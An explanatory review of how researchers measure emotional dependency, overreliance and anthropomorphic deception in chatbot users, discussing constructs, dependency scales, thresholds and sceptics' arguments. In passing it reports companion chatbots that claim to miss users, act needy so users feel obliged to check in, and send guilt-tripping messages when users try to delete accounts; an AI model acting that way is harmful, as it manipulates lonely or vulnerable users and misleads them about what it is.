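# Measuring emotional dependency, overreliance and anthropomorphic deception in chatbot users

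## What do these three harms have in common, and why are they hard to measure?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. People use them for much more than looking things up. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults use them for companionship. As this kind of use has spread, researchers, companies and lawmakers have come to worry about three harms in particular.

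*Emotional dependency* is reliance on a chatbot for comfort that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's functioning. An example is a student who talks through every quarrel with a chatbot, cannot sleep until she has done so, and no longer rings her friends. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, or delegating to AI what a person ought to do herself. For example, a clerk copies a filing deadline from a chatbot without checking it, and misses the real deadline, which was a week earlier. *Anthropomorphic deception* means misleading users about what a system is or can feel, through humanlike cues such as a name, first-person speech or stated feelings. For example, a companion app greets a user with "I missed you today", and he comes to believe that something was waiting for him. These are working definitions, and researchers disagree about where the boundaries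 of each lie.

The three harms are hard to measure because part of each occurs in the user's mind, where researchers can't observe it directly. Each name also implies a judgment. "Overreliance" implies a right amount of reliance, "dependency" implies a point at which seeking comfort becomes harmful, and "deception" implies a truth that the user lacks. Anyone counting cases therefore has to find something observable to count and decide what good use would look like. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is that the user accepted an output that was wrong. Emotional engagement has no equivalent threshold, because nobody has a standard for how much comfort is too much.

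### Constructs and indicators

Social scientists have long faced this difficulty, since they study things like intelligence, ideology and social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social-science approach to it into computing. A *construct* is something a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe, and so must infer from observable things that seem related to it. An *indicator* is the observable quantity that stands in for the construct, such as a questionnaire score or the share of a person's messages that software flags. *Operationalisation* is the step from the construct to the indicator, and it always involves assumptions.

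Socioeconomic status is one of their simpler examples. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use income instead. This works reasonably well for telling a chief executive from a barista, but it classes an artist with a large fortune and small earnings as poor. In a more damaging case, American healthcare software chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Its designers wanted to find the people with the greatest needs and used cost as a proxy. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, Black patients made up only 18% of the patients selected. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the mistake was treating cost as a measure of need.

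*Reliability* is the degree to which an indicator gives the same result when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of a respected New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, although the quality of the teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Construct validity* is the degree to which an indicator measures the construct it is supposed to measure. An indicator can be reliable without being valid. Bathroom scales, for example, are highly reliable, and taller people do tend to weigh more, but scales are still a poor way to measure height.

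More data does not necessarily help either. For a plain quantity like height, Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement as the true value plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

The average of many measurements approaches the true height if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but not if they lean one way. Both men and women overstate their height on dating sites, men more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise but wrong answer. Chatbot studies could easily have a similar problem, because people who feel embarrassed about confiding in a machine may understate how much they do it every time a researcher asks.

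Construct validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for it into seven kinds. For a questionnaire that is supposed to measure emotional dependency, they would look something like this:

| Kind of validity | Question | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible at all? | Someone who has opened a chatbot twice scores near the top |
| Content | Do the items cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Every item concerns time spent; none concerns distress or neglected friends |
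| Convergent | Do scores agree with sound existing measures of the same construct? | Scores bear no relation to careful clinical interviews |
| Discriminant | Do scores stay apart from measures of other constructs? | Scores follow loneliness so closely that a loneliness test would do as well |
| Predictive | Do scores predict related facts that the items left out? | High scorers take a week-long outage as calmly as low scorers |
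| Hypothesis | Do scores bear out well-supported ideas about the construct? | People who have repeatedly failed to cut down score no higher than casual users |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | A school bans students who mostly practise French with a chatbot |

Before measuring a construct such as dependency, researchers have to say which version of it they mean. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four levels: the loose background concept, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. Separating them helps people see whether they disagree about a conceptual question, such as whether a nightly chat that leaves someone calmer can be dependency at all, or an operational one, such as whether a given questionnaire captures dependency as defined.

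The distinction matters here because critics fault the same instruments for opposite reasons. Some researchers fear that existing measures miss people in trouble. Others warn that much so-called "AI dependence" may be sensible delegation, comparable to using a calculator. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies of problematic AI use, makes this argument. A better questionnaire will not settle the disagreement if the two sides want to measure different things.

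### From a feature of the chatbot to a person's life

Indicators of these harms measure different stages of a process. A feature of the chatbot, such as a warm tone, leads the user to perceive or believe something. The user then does something, such as writing more or taking advice, and eventually their sleep, friendships, marks or mood may change. The public worries mostly about this last stage, but the earlier ones are much easier to measure, so researchers can be tempted to measure an early stage and assume the rest follow.

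*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) shows why the assumption is unsafe. In its experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked for about four minutes with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, an informal style, varying response times and a warm, inquisitive manner. The least humanlike was neutral and factual. Participants rated the humanlike version 0.386 points higher on a five-point scale from "machine-like" to "humanlike", but did not rate it significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent. They sent it slightly more messages (a quarter of a standard deviation). But in a game where they chose how many points to entrust to the AI, they gave both versions nearly the same number.

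So the feature changed a perception and one behaviour, but not another behaviour. Even the effect on perception was inconsistent. The abstract describes a reliable increase across all sampled countries, but the country estimates were significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could easily have missed small effects. It also cannot show the effects of confiding in a chatbot for months, because participants only talked to it about food for four minutes.

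Users' beliefs about a chatbot also don't always predict how they act. According to the overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), whether people take a system's advice seems to depend more on how competent they think it is than on whether they think it has feelings. A user may believe that the chatbot loves her and still ignore its advice about her pension, while someone who thinks it is just a clever machine may do everything it suggests.

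Behaviour relevant to overreliance can also be much more common than observable harm. Nguyen and colleagues read 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, two apps for talking with artificial characters. They found at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. Treating the first figure as a rate of harm would overstate observable harm by a factor of six, but the second figure leaves out any harm that didn't show up in the chat. Attachment can also increase without an increase in dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites work by Chandra and colleagues in which attachment to the AI rose over five weeks of social and emotional use but dependence did not.

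Evidence about the last link has to come from people's lives, preferably over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through reduced contact with other people. This outcome is much closer to what worries the public than a rating of humanlikeness. The study still leaves open what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot (the *counterfactual*), since people who are already becoming isolated have more reason than most to seek a companion that always answers.

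### One man, five descriptions

Suppose Dennis, 61, lives alone in a town he moved to after a divorce. He talks to a chatbot for about forty minutes at ten every evening. He tells it about his day and his son, feels better afterwards, and usually does what it suggests. He has told his sister that it "cares" about him. Five research teams study him, each using a different indicator.

The team that counts **hours of use** records a little under five hours a week for Dennis, which doesn't distinguish him from a man who practises Spanish at ten every evening. Duration may not be the right measure either. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25 in the United States and compared the 74 who felt dependent with the rest. The dependent group used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session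 length did not differ significantly, although legislation on companion chatbots has focused on long sessions. Dennis has one long session a day, so a law about session length might apply to him even though counting how often he opens the app would not identify him.

The results of a **questionnaire** depend heavily on its wording. Dennis would probably reject the statement "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", if only because he has never been without the chatbot. He might well accept "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", an item that Dagnino and colleagues found in a scale that one study used for AI dependence. His score would also leave out things he might say about himself if asked directly. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, even the young adults who called themselves dependent scored, overall, on the "disagree" side of existing dependence scales. The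 scales may miss something real, or young people may use the word for something milder than the scales' designers had in mind. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested a narrower, five-item scale on 5,855 participants. They built it to isolate emotional dependence from task use and time spent, so Dennis's habit of following advice should not affect his score.

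A **log classifier** is software that labels conversations. Nguyen and colleagues' codes include sharing one's private life, treating the AI as a genuine companion and trusting its personal advice, though they note that no single code establishes dependence or harm. Dennis's conversations would probably receive all three labels within a week. The classifier instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, are stricter about attachment. They exclude gratitude, a single instance of feeling understood, and deep disclosure without emotional dependence or relationship language. Under those rules, Dennis could talk about his son for a month and be flagged only when he typed that he knew the chatbot cared.

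In an **accuracy test**, researchers show Dennis a set of chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones he accepts. If he accepts four out of five, that is good evidence of overreliance on questions of that sort. The test doesn't measure loneliness, and a man who rejected every wrong answer could still be unable to get through an evening alone. The result is also weak evidence of how Dennis treats the advice he actually follows, because nobody knows the correct answer to a question like whether he should write to his ex-wife.

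The last team asks Dennis a **belief question**: is the chatbot conscious, and does it care? He answers yes. He may mean it literally, or figuratively, as when people say a car hates the cold. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious on a scale that offered the option. When asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of the same people mentioned consciousness. The scale may have prompted an opinion that hardly any of them already held. Even if Dennis sincerely believes that the chatbot is conscious and cares, whether it deceived him depends on where he got the idea and what counts as deception.

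All five descriptions can be accurate at once, and none of them covers what has happened to his life. The evening talks may have given him the nerve to join a walking club, or they may have replaced his phone calls to his son. To find out, somebody would have to follow him for months and have some idea of how Dennis would have spent his evenings without the app.

### One word for several things, several words for one

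Psychologists have names for two mistakes people make when several indicators are in use. The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a label, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that they capture different things because their labels differ. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the jingle fallacy with "orderliness", a label that covers both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", and the jangle fallacy with "grit" and "conscientiousness". Shared labels are very common. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* reports that a database of psychological tests contained 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Jingle errors still get less attention than jangle errors. One reason, according to *Beyond redundancy*, is that standard statistical tools are good at finding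 two measures that duplicate each other.

In research on chatbots, "dependence" is probably the term used least consistently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, uses it for building a helpful tool into one's routine, which can be entirely functional. Several of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed use it as a synonym for addiction. Of six studies that set out to examine psychological and emotional dependence, four used items that the reviewers judged to measure addictive or compulsive behaviour instead.

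The opposite error appears in the same review. Four studies used versions of one addiction scale first written for social media, but one called its subject "problematic use" and the other three called theirs "dependence". A reader collecting evidence on both could mistake results from nearly the same questions for findings about two separate phenomena.

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) observes that current scales usually combine different forms of reliance into one severity score, so someone who uses a chatbot to plan the week can score the same as someone who has lost confidence in their own judgement. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, argues for measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, and a high trust score may be reasonable if the system deserves it. However, Dagnino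 and colleagues found that the "functional dependence" items in one scale for dependence on language models largely reflect trust in what the AI produces. A researcher using that scale could report that dependence had risen when users had only come to trust the answers more, possibly because the answers had improved.

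## When does attachment to a chatbot become emotional dependency?

Turning to a chatbot for comfort is too common to be a sign of emotional dependency by itself. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share is almost half. Researchers have several ways of telling dependency from ordinary reliance, but these methods don't all identify the same people as dependent.

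### Three accounts of dependency

Some researchers treat dependency as a *behavioural addiction*, an addiction to an activity rather than a substance. Many use Mark Griffiths's components model, which Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) apply to chatbots in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* The model has six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts (*salience*), they use it to change how they feel (*mood modification*), they need more of it for the same effect (*tolerance*), they feel bad without it (*withdrawal*), it damages their work or relationships (*conflict*), and they go back to it after trying to stop (*relapse*). A clear case would be a man who plans his day around an AI girlfriend, has lost a job because of the relationship, and has gone back to the app after three attempts to quit.

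Some users describe themselves as addicted to chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed such accounts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* and found three patterns: escapist role play, companionship, and endless rounds of question and answer. Only companionship clearly involves emotional dependency. Someone who stays up until four in the morning asking factual questions may well have a problem without being emotionally attached to the chatbot.

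*Attachment theory* concerns emotional bonds rather than habits. Psychologists developed it to explain how infants relate to their caregivers, and later extended it to adult love and grief. In the classic version, an attachment bond has four functions. The person wants to stay close to the other (*proximity seeking*), turns to them in distress (*safe haven*), draws confidence from them to explore the world (*secure base*), and suffers when they are apart (*separation distress*). In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) asked 56 Chinese adults questions such as whom they most liked to spend time with. Of these, 52% met the study's lenient criterion for seeking proximity to AI, which required choosing AI on only one of two questions. The researchers did not test separation distress.

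On this theory, whether an attachment is a problem depends on its quality, because nearly everybody has attachments. Yang and Oshio describe *anxious* attachment to AI as a strong need for reassurance from it and a fear of inadequate responses, and *avoidant* attachment as discomfort with closeness. An anxious user who asks her companion ten times a night whether it is still fond of her would be a likelier candidate for dependency than someone with a calm, affectionate bond, even if they both talked for an hour. As Yang and Oshio acknowledge, the theory doesn't fully apply to chatbots, because a chatbot cannot decide to abandon anyone. But companies can alter a chatbot, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* documents users' grief when that happens.

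On the third account, dependency requires *impairment*. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reserves the word "dependence" for use that involves impaired control or harm to a person's functioning. Yan first tried to sort the research into use for tasks, use for emotional connection, and badly regulated use. This didn't work because the first two categories describe what people want from a chatbot and the third describes how well they control their use, so Yan now treats purpose and control as separate dimensions. For example, a widow can confide in a chatbot every evening and be in full control of her use, while a student who only wants help with essays may be unable to stop.

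Some authors worry more about autonomy than about daily functioning. A Greek news report, Vimatisko's *Chatbot αντί για ψυχολόγο;* (2026), describes a journal article that lists loss of autonomy among five risks of chatbot use. The argument is that people who consult a chatbot over even small decisions may gradually stop trusting their own judgement.

These accounts can give quite different readings of the same behaviour. Suppose Ana, 29, talks to a companion character most evenings:

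| What Ana does | Addiction account | Attachment account | Impairment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the character at work | Salience | Proximity seeking | Matters if her work suffers |
| Turns to it after a quarrel | Mood modification | Safe haven | No sign of harm |
| Is miserable during a two-day outage | Withdrawal | Separation distress | Matters if she can't sleep or work |
| Talks for longer than she did last year | Possibly tolerance | Possibly a deepening bond | Matters if she gives up something important |
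| Deletes the app and reinstalls it the next day | Relapse | Possibly an anxious bond | Impaired control |

Ana's misery during the outage is a symptom on the addiction account, but on the attachment account it is what people normally feel when parted from someone they love. A researcher who knows only that she was miserable cannot choose between these readings.

### The threshold problem

A wrong answer can show when someone relies too much on a chatbot's factual advice, but comfort has no equivalent test. Anyone counting cases of emotional dependency therefore has to choose a threshold and defend it, and a low threshold can include most users. In one study covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence on the researchers' questionnaire. Something so mild and common may not deserve to be called dependency.

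Ranking the terms by severity doesn't remove the difficulty. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, proposes a pyramid with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top, where each level includes the one below. Problematic use involves distress or impaired functioning, but Vasiliu defines dependence as frequent use and a perceived need for the chatbot, which doesn't have to involve loss of control or clear impairment. A frequent user who feels she needs her chatbot, but has no distress or impairment, would therefore be dependent without meeting the definition of problematic use, which dependence is supposed to include.

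The main candidates for a line are intensity, compulsion, exclusivity and impairment.

Intensity is the easiest to measure, but it can misclassify people. Suppose we count anyone who talks to a chatbot for more than two hours a day as dependent. Ruth, who is 82 and housebound, talks to one for three hours about gardens and detective novels, sleeps well and enjoys her neighbours' visits. She would count as dependent. Tom would not, because he talks for only twenty minutes, but he does it at three every morning and keeps missing work. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* notes that some addiction researchers reject frequency or amount of use as sufficient for this sort of reason. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol. Many people watch television for longer, but he was a clinical case because his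 sleep and work suffered and he could not stop ruminating. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and drop the love themes, and he improved over the next ten days. He was not asked to abstain, which is not how one would normally treat an addiction, though this is only one patient.

Compulsion looks like a better criterion. A nurse has deleted her companion app four times because she would like to read in the evenings again, and each time she has reinstalled it within a day. Her work and friendships are fine. Yan would count her as dependent, because Yan's definition requires impaired control but not harm to functioning. Authors who require both would disagree. One possible sign of compulsion is wanting something more while liking it less. *When the market asks no price* reports an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which 23.4% of participants showed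 this pattern. The pattern helps distinguish people who come back to an app because they enjoy it from people who come back regardless. But a habit can be outside someone's control without being a serious problem. Many people check the news more than they enjoy it, and few of them need help.

Whether someone confides only in a chatbot depends heavily on who else they can confide in. A gay teenager in a hostile family may do so, quite sensibly, until he can leave home. Harvard D3, a research institute, summarises a study in which users of the companion app Replika rated their AI companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. That ranking doesn't show whether their friendships had got worse or had never been close. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* more usefully describes unhealthy dependence as dependence that detracts from a person's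 other relationships and interests. On that view, the teenager is not unhealthily dependent unless the chatbot has made him lose a friend or stopped him from making one.

Impairment is probably the most defensible threshold for dependency, because it concerns what people fear, but its cause is hard to establish. A student who stops attending lectures and talks to a chatbot all day may have depression that began long before. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression were associated with later AI dependence, but not the other way round. Impairment can also be temporary. According to *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a five-year study of several suspected addictions found that excessive involvement was often transient, so a bad month after a divorce should probably not count. An impairment threshold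 would also miss some losses of autonomy. A woman who asks a chatbot to approve every text message may maintain good friendships with its help, and find out only during an outage that she no longer trusts herself to write a message alone.

Definitions also conflict over coping. Vasiliu's provisional criteria for problematic use are loss of control, impaired functioning, persistence despite known harm, and emotional reliance, which includes using the chatbot to cope with distress. Yet *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, a study of compulsive daydreamers in Hungary, sets out a definition of behavioural addiction that excludes any activity that results from a coping strategy, whether or not the strategy helps. It also excludes behaviour that an underlying disorder explains, behaviour that someone wilfully chooses, and intense involvement without impairment or distress.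 If a lonely man talks to a chatbot to get through his evenings, that counts towards a diagnosis under Vasiliu's criteria but rules one out under the other definition. Most people who rely on a chatbot emotionally are presumably coping with something, so the coping exclusion, strictly applied, would leave very few cases of emotional dependency that were also addictions.

### The sceptics' case

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They argue that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly, and that researchers have treated everyday behaviour as a disorder before. They found at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders.

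Borrowing criteria in this way risks circularity. If a questionnaire covers only salience, tolerance and withdrawal, a high score will look like addiction whatever the cause. A new father would score high on such a questionnaire if he thought about his baby all day, wanted more and more time with her, felt miserable on business trips and had started to neglect his work. Researchers who take problematic use seriously also accept this criticism. Vasiliu warns of a "conceptual tautology", and Dagnino and colleagues found that most of the scales they reviewed were based on the assumption that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling, gaming or social-media problems. One of the studies they reviewed had taken seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

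Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They say research on chatbots had not provided that evidence. They add that wrongly labelling a behaviour an addiction can do harm, including needless treatment and excessive regulation of tools that help people. Ruth's doctor, for example, might mistake her attachment for an addiction and persuade her to give up the best part of her day.

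*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later critical narrative review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which covers attachment as well as addiction. In the review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction. In their view, researchers often confuse attachment with other things, such as enjoying a chatbot's company or sensing a social presence, and group very different machines together. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. Feeling supported is not the same as having a secure base or suffering on separation.

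The review has serious limits of its own. The records of its original database search had been lost, so every included study was rechecked, and the resulting set is described as non-exhaustive. It covers work from 2010 to 2025, including research on care robots and scripted chatbots, which differ greatly from the companions people use now. More importantly, the lack of good evidence for dependency doesn't show that dependency is rare. Yan identified 22 studies with direct evidence about users and judged that none could support a firm causal claim. That evidence is too weak to justify either announcing a new addiction or telling worried parents that nothing is wrong.

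### Are chatbots different from earlier technologies?

The main reply to the sceptics is that comparisons with television, smartphones or video games miss what is new about chatbots. Isbulan and colleagues argue that personal, humanlike responses may meet social and emotional needs more powerfully than earlier internet services did, and that constant availability makes habits easier to form. Vasiliu calls the mechanism "dialogical reinforcement". A chatbot replies immediately to everything the user says, whereas rewards on social media come intermittently and from other people. Harvard D3 summarises the view that companions are "hyper attachment objects" because they answer the user, unlike a celebrity or a teddy bear, to which people can also become attached.

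Some products also seem to encourage the attachment. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that appear needy, so that users feel obliged to check on them every day. According to Neuroscience News, Shen and colleagues argue that companies fuel dependency by sending "guilt-tripping" messages when a user tries to delete an account.

The Hungarian clinicians Treuer and Incze (2026) go further in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. They propose an addiction framework because intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their article is a viewpoint that draws on emerging clinical observations, and it cannot establish how often this happens.

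This reply gives good reasons to look for dependency, but it doesn't show how much there is. It also creates a problem for the addiction account, because if chatbots really are so different from gambling and gaming, criteria borrowed from those activities are likely to fit them badly. The sceptics' historical argument has a weakness too. Not every worry about a new pastime turned out to be a panic, and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases now includes gaming disorder. Past panics should make researchers ask for better evidence, but they can't show whether people become dependent on chatbots.

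### What does the chatbot replace?

It matters what time with a chatbot replaces, and even a perfect measure of reliance would leave that out. Suppose Omar and Beth each talk to a chatbot for an hour every night and give identical answers to every question about it. Omar used to spend that hour on the phone with friends, while Beth, who has just moved to a new city, used to spend it watching television alone.

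Suppose Omar and Beth both now rate their well-being at 5 out of 10, but without the chatbot Omar would be at 7 and Beth at 3. The chatbot has then lowered Omar's score by two points and raised Beth's by two. The average effect is zero and their current scores are the same, so a study that relied on either comparison would miss both effects. Nobody can observe the 7 or the 3, so researchers have to estimate them from other people or from the same people at other times.

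*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people who use a chatbot a similar amount can do so for casual enjoyment, for a little extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions. The study examines whether older people's human connections alter the relationship between companionship use and loneliness. This is a sensible question, although a year of talking to a chatbot may already have changed those connections.

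What a user would do without the chatbot can also change over time. In her first month, Beth's chatbot replaces television, but by her second year it may be replacing the choir she would otherwise have joined. For someone else, it may replace drinking or a therapist. Vimatisko's report lists delay in seeking professional help as another of the five risks, and a user who feels somewhat better may be especially likely to put off seeking help.

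Researchers who define dependency by impairment need to know how a user would have fared without the chatbot, because it can't have impaired someone who would have been just as badly off anyway. They don't need this comparison if they define dependency by compulsion, because a user might be unable to stop and still be better off than they would have been alone. A user can also be impaired without being compelled, for example if they could stop tomorrow but are losing friends over their chatbot use.

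### Who decides?

Suppose Ruth says the chatbot is the best part of her day, and her daughter calls it an unhealthy obsession. Ruth knows much more than her daughter does about what she gets from the conversations. She also has the right to value things her daughter finds pathetic, just as people may value a religion, a hobby or a marriage that their family looks down on.

But users can misjudge their own dependency in either direction. The newspaper To Vima describes research in which 824 adults assessed their own Instagram use. When the researchers encouraged them to see it as addictive, most readily did, including many who had no real symptoms. Users may also be slow to see a problem in something they love. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including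 withdrawal symptoms. Valuing the bond therefore doesn't prove that it is harmless. But on the attachment account, we would expect the same result without any harm, since people usually miss what they value.

Observers have their own biases. Clinicians mostly see people in trouble, and relatives may find the relationship embarrassing. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found cognitive dissonance and social stigma among people with close chatbot relationships. Someone who expects ridicule may hide the relationship or come to share other people's low opinion of it. *What is Digital Attachment?* criticises the debate for swinging between treating these bonds as addictive pathologies and romanticising them as harmless, and proposes "digital attachment" as a term for a lasting, emotionally invested bond. A neutral term lets a researcher record that someone has such a bond before deciding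 whether it is bad for them.

Ruth is mostly the one to say whether her evenings are worth having, but her daughter may be better placed to notice matters of fact, such as whether Ruth has stopped taking her medication or no longer opens the door to her neighbours. Compulsion is the only one of the four criteria based on the user's own standard, since the nurse who keeps reinstalling her app is failing to do what she herself wants. That makes it the least paternalistic, but it misses a person who gradually stops wanting friends, because she will never try to cut down.

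## What do dependency questionnaires measure?

A dependency questionnaire asks people to rate statements such as "I feel anxious without a chatbot" and turns the ratings into a score. Almost all of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed used surveys of this kind. The statements can describe compulsion or impairment, but they can also describe finding a chatbot useful or pleasant, and a total score doesn't show which of these produced it.

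### How researchers build a scale

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps to develop the AIDep-22, a scale for students, in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*. They first divided dependence on AI into four parts: emotional dependence, functional dependence (needing AI to get tasks done), cognitive dependence (handing over one's thinking) and loss of control. They wrote 26 statements, or *items*, for students to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five experts judged whether each item was clear, relevant and necessary. The researchers then dropped four items that mostly repeated others, reworded five, and tested the remaining 22 on 30 students. They then gave the scale to two separate groups of 400 students at one university.

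They used the first group for *exploratory factor analysis*, which looks for clusters of items that people answer in similar ways. If students who feel uneasy without AI also tend to feel frustrated without it, one underlying *factor* may explain both answers. The basic model is:

x = λF + e

Here x is a person's answer to an item, F is their level on the factor, λ (the *loading*) is the strength of the connection between the factor and the answer, and e is everything else that affects the answer. In standardised units, a loading of 0.77 means that the factor accounts for 0.77², or 59%, of the variation in answers to that item. Wu and colleagues found four clusters, which matched the four parts they had planned and accounted for about 63% of the variation. A single factor accounted for only about 27%.

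*Confirmatory factor analysis* works the other way round. Researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor, then test how well that model reproduces the correlations in new data. One common measure of misfit is the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

χ² measures the gap between the model and the data, N is the number of people, and df (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted the model. In the second group of students, χ² was 228.9, df was 203 and N was 400, which gives an RMSEA of 0.018. Researchers usually call anything below 0.05 a good fit, so this was an excellent one.

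Researchers also check *internal consistency*, the degree to which the items go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items with an average correlation of r is approximately:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The AIDep-22 has a high alpha of 0.87, but alpha rises with the number of items. Twenty-two items with an average correlation of only 0.23 would reach 0.87, while five items with the same average would reach 0.60.

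The last step is to compare the scores with other measures. Students with higher AIDep-22 scores used AI more often (a correlation of 0.37) and had less confidence in their academic abilities (−0.46).

### Why a good fit is not enough

None of these statistics depends on what the items mean. Factor analysis uses only the numerical responses, so Wu and colleagues would have got exactly the same fit if they had called their scale "appreciation of AI as a study aid". That name might have suited some items better, such as "Using AI to assist my studies makes me feel calm and relaxed". The researchers adapted the functional dependence items from questionnaires about technology acceptance, which ask how useful people find a tool. A student who finds AI very useful but could happily give it up might agree with several of these items.

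The scores are another reason to doubt the scale. Wu and colleagues classify an average rating of 3.50 or more as high dependence. The mean among their 800 students was 3.94, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, nearly nine in ten students would count as highly dependent. Yet 85% of the students used AI fewer than five times a week. Eighty-eight said they used it rarely or never, but the lowest average rating in the sample was 2.41. Someone who hardly ever uses AI ought to score close to 1 on a scale of AI dependence, so the scale seems to lack even face validity for these students.

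Perhaps many of the students tended to agree with whatever they read. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing items about distress with items about feeling supported. But agreeing with either kind of item raises the score, so mixing them doesn't separate dependent students from those who tend to agree. Items that a dependent person would reject, such as "I can easily go a week without AI", would separate them better.

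The total score is also hard to interpret. The correlations between the four factors were only 0.21 to 0.26, so no two factors share more than about 7% of their variation. One student might get a high total by panicking whenever the chatbot is down, and another by calmly delegating every essay to it.

### The main scales compared

| Scale | Length and rating | Main source of the items | What it covers | Example of its content |
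|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 items, 1–4 | Psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder | Addiction symptoms | Becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICDS) | 8 items, 1–7 | Smartphone and social-media addiction scales | One overall dimension | Life without chatbots would be uncomfortable |
| LLM-D12 | 12 items, 1–6 | Theory of task-related and relational reliance | Instrumental and relationship dependency | Feeling less alone when needing to talk |
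| Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS) | 20 items, 1–6 | Internet addiction scales and student interviews | Uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impact | Feeling bad when the server crashes |
| AIDep-22 | 22 items, 1–5 | Phone addiction and technology acceptance scales | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control | Being unable to resist using AI |
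| AI Chatbot Emotional Dependence Scale (AIED) | 5 items | Written for adolescents' emotional use | One emotional dimension | Relying on a chatbot for comfort |

Even the scoring needs checking. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has eleven items rated from 1 to 4, so the highest possible total is 44. But Vasiliu gives the range as 11 to 55, which would require five answer options per item. A total of 40 is close to the maximum of 44, but would look only fairly high on Vasiliu's range.

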